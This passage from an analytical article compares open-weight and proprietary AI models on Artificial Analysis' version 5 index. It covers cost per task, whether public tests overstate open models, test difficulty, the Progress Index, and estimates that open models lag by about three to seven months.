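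Open-weight models had also lost much of their cost advantage. In June, GLM-5.2 had cost less than half as much per task as GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on version 4.1.1 but $5.01 on version 5. Its price per token was the same, so the tasks in version 5 must require far more tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored 55. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort cost $0.98 and scored 35, which was still higher than GLM-5.3's score.

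Version 5 may put text-only models such as GLM-5.3 at a further disadvantage. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis left out the exam questions that contain images. According to Artificial Analysis, in version 5 models that accept images receive them in HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which together make up 15% of the index.

### Why the gap widened

The best open-weight model's gap to the leader grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis. Both figures appear to refer to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. If they do compare the same models at the same time, the change of tests caused the whole increase. The best open-weight models were probably at least six points behind in September, because when version 4.3 came out, the two leaders scored 53, and neither GLM-5.3 nor K3 was among the next four models the firm listed, the last of which scored 47.

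The rule about weights also accounts for 14 points of the 26-point gap, because it excludes K3.1 Pro, which scored 14 points more than GLM-5.3.

One explanation for the wider gap is that public tests had overstated the abilities of open-weight models, because their makers had trained them on those tests or on very similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, offers the most direct evidence. It compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. However, the private benchmarks may also have been harder or have tested different skills.

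The results on version 5 only partly fit this explanation. The table shows how far Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind Claude Opus 5.5 on each test, in percentage points and in index points.

| Test | Weight | Access | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Index points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | public | 34 | 59 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | public | 37 | 68 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | private | 28 or less | 46 | 2.7 or more |
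| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | private | 45 | 61 | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | public | 67 | 67 or less | 0 or less |
| Other four tests | 40% | mostly private | – | – | about 1 or less, on balance with the row above |
| **Total** | | | | | **12** |

Two public tests account for almost seven of the twelve points. Both were new in version 5. The third new test, FrontierCode, is private, and it contributed less than either of them unless K3.1 Pro scored below about 25% on it. The HLE-Diamond result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that public questions help open models. Its questions come from an exam that has been public since early 2025, so Moonshot had plenty of time to train on them, yet K3.1 Pro was 31 percentage points behind.

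Terminal-Bench-Science is less clear evidence because it was new, and a public test can overstate a model's ability only if the developer has had time to train on it or on similar tasks.

Open-weight models also did well on some private tests. On AutomationBench-AA, GLM-5.3 came third in September with 62.2%, behind GPT-6 Astra and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 but ahead of every Anthropic model. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1672 Elo on what appears to be AA-Briefcase, about level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 1669.

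The earlier revisions also suggest that private tests don't have a large effect, since the leads should have changed more if they did. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, the private share more than doubled, to 45%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GLM-5.3-Flash grew only from four points to five. Claude Opus 5's lead over the same model grew from six points to nine, and its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 grew from ten to fifteen.

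The other explanation is that the new tests are harder and require models to work independently for longer. Harder tests can widen a gap in points even if the models' abilities stay the same. Suppose one model has three times another's odds of solving any given task. If the stronger model solves 95% of the tasks on an easy test, the weaker one solves 86%, a gap of nine points. If the stronger model solves 60% on a harder test, the weaker one solves 33%, and the gap grows to 27 points.

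On CritPt, for example, Artificial Analysis left out the 30 easier problems and used only the 40 hard ones, on which Claude Opus 5.5 was 16 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. If both models could also solve the 30 easier problems, the gap on all 70 would be only 9 points.

But difficulty in this sense is not enough either, because version 4.3 was not too easy for the leaders, who scored only 53 when it came out. The new tests must also emphasize skills in which open-weight models are weaker, such as running scientific analyses or writing code that a project's maintainers would accept.

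SemiAnalysis describes a longer pattern that fits this view. It divides the history of language models into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and sets the best result of each era to 100. Meta's Llama 2 began the first era at 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models eventually caught up on those tests, but by then the proprietary ones had moved on to harder work. The gap therefore tends to shrink on a fixed set of tests and widen again when new tests replace them.

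Separating the two explanations requires public and private tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Artificial Analysis published a sample of AA-Omniscience questions that it had matched to the private ones. If future open-weight models do better on the sample than on the private questions, and proprietary models do not, then public tests overstate open-weight models' abilities. AutomationBench would allow the same comparison, because its private tasks are a held-out part of a larger set.

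If difficulty is the main cause, the gap should instead be wider on hard tasks than on easy ones within any single test, public or private. Artificial Analysis has the per-task results needed to check this. Until someone does, the wider gap on version 5 is better evidence that open-weight models are weak at certain new tasks than that their earlier scores were inflated.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to put models from different years on one scale. The firm has not explained the calculation in detail, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's similar index, shows how this kind of method can compare models that never took the same test.

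For example, an old model may have taken only tests A and B, and a new one only tests C and D. If other models took both B and C, their results show how much harder C is than B, so the old and new models can be compared. A low score on a very hard test then counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The method corrects for difficulty, but not for training on the test questions. If many models had seen the questions, the test would look easier than it is.

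### The standing in December 2026

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, eight days after version 5 came out. The release cut the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best downloadable model from 26 points to 12, although no model's score had changed.

Raschka reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on 3 December with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, was the highest-scoring American open-weight model, with 323.

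Raschka measures the gap as the number of days between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score at the beginning of September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Ergo was 177 days behind.

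Other estimates are somewhat longer.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Progress Index | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI | computer security tests | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. Task length for closed models doubled about every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is 0.8 doublings, which gives the 4.4 months (0.8 × 5.5). Mozilla advocates open-source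 software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average, which is based on different data.

Mozilla also reported that the best open model was only three points behind on the index, and that the gap "resets every release cycle". Its report appeared before version 5, so the three-point gap is on version 4.1.1. The estimate in months does not depend on the index, so the change of tests affects it less.

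The lag was longer in computer security. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's computer security index, but Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier.

These estimates compare only models that people outside the companies could use or test. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between the companies could be larger or smaller than the published lag.
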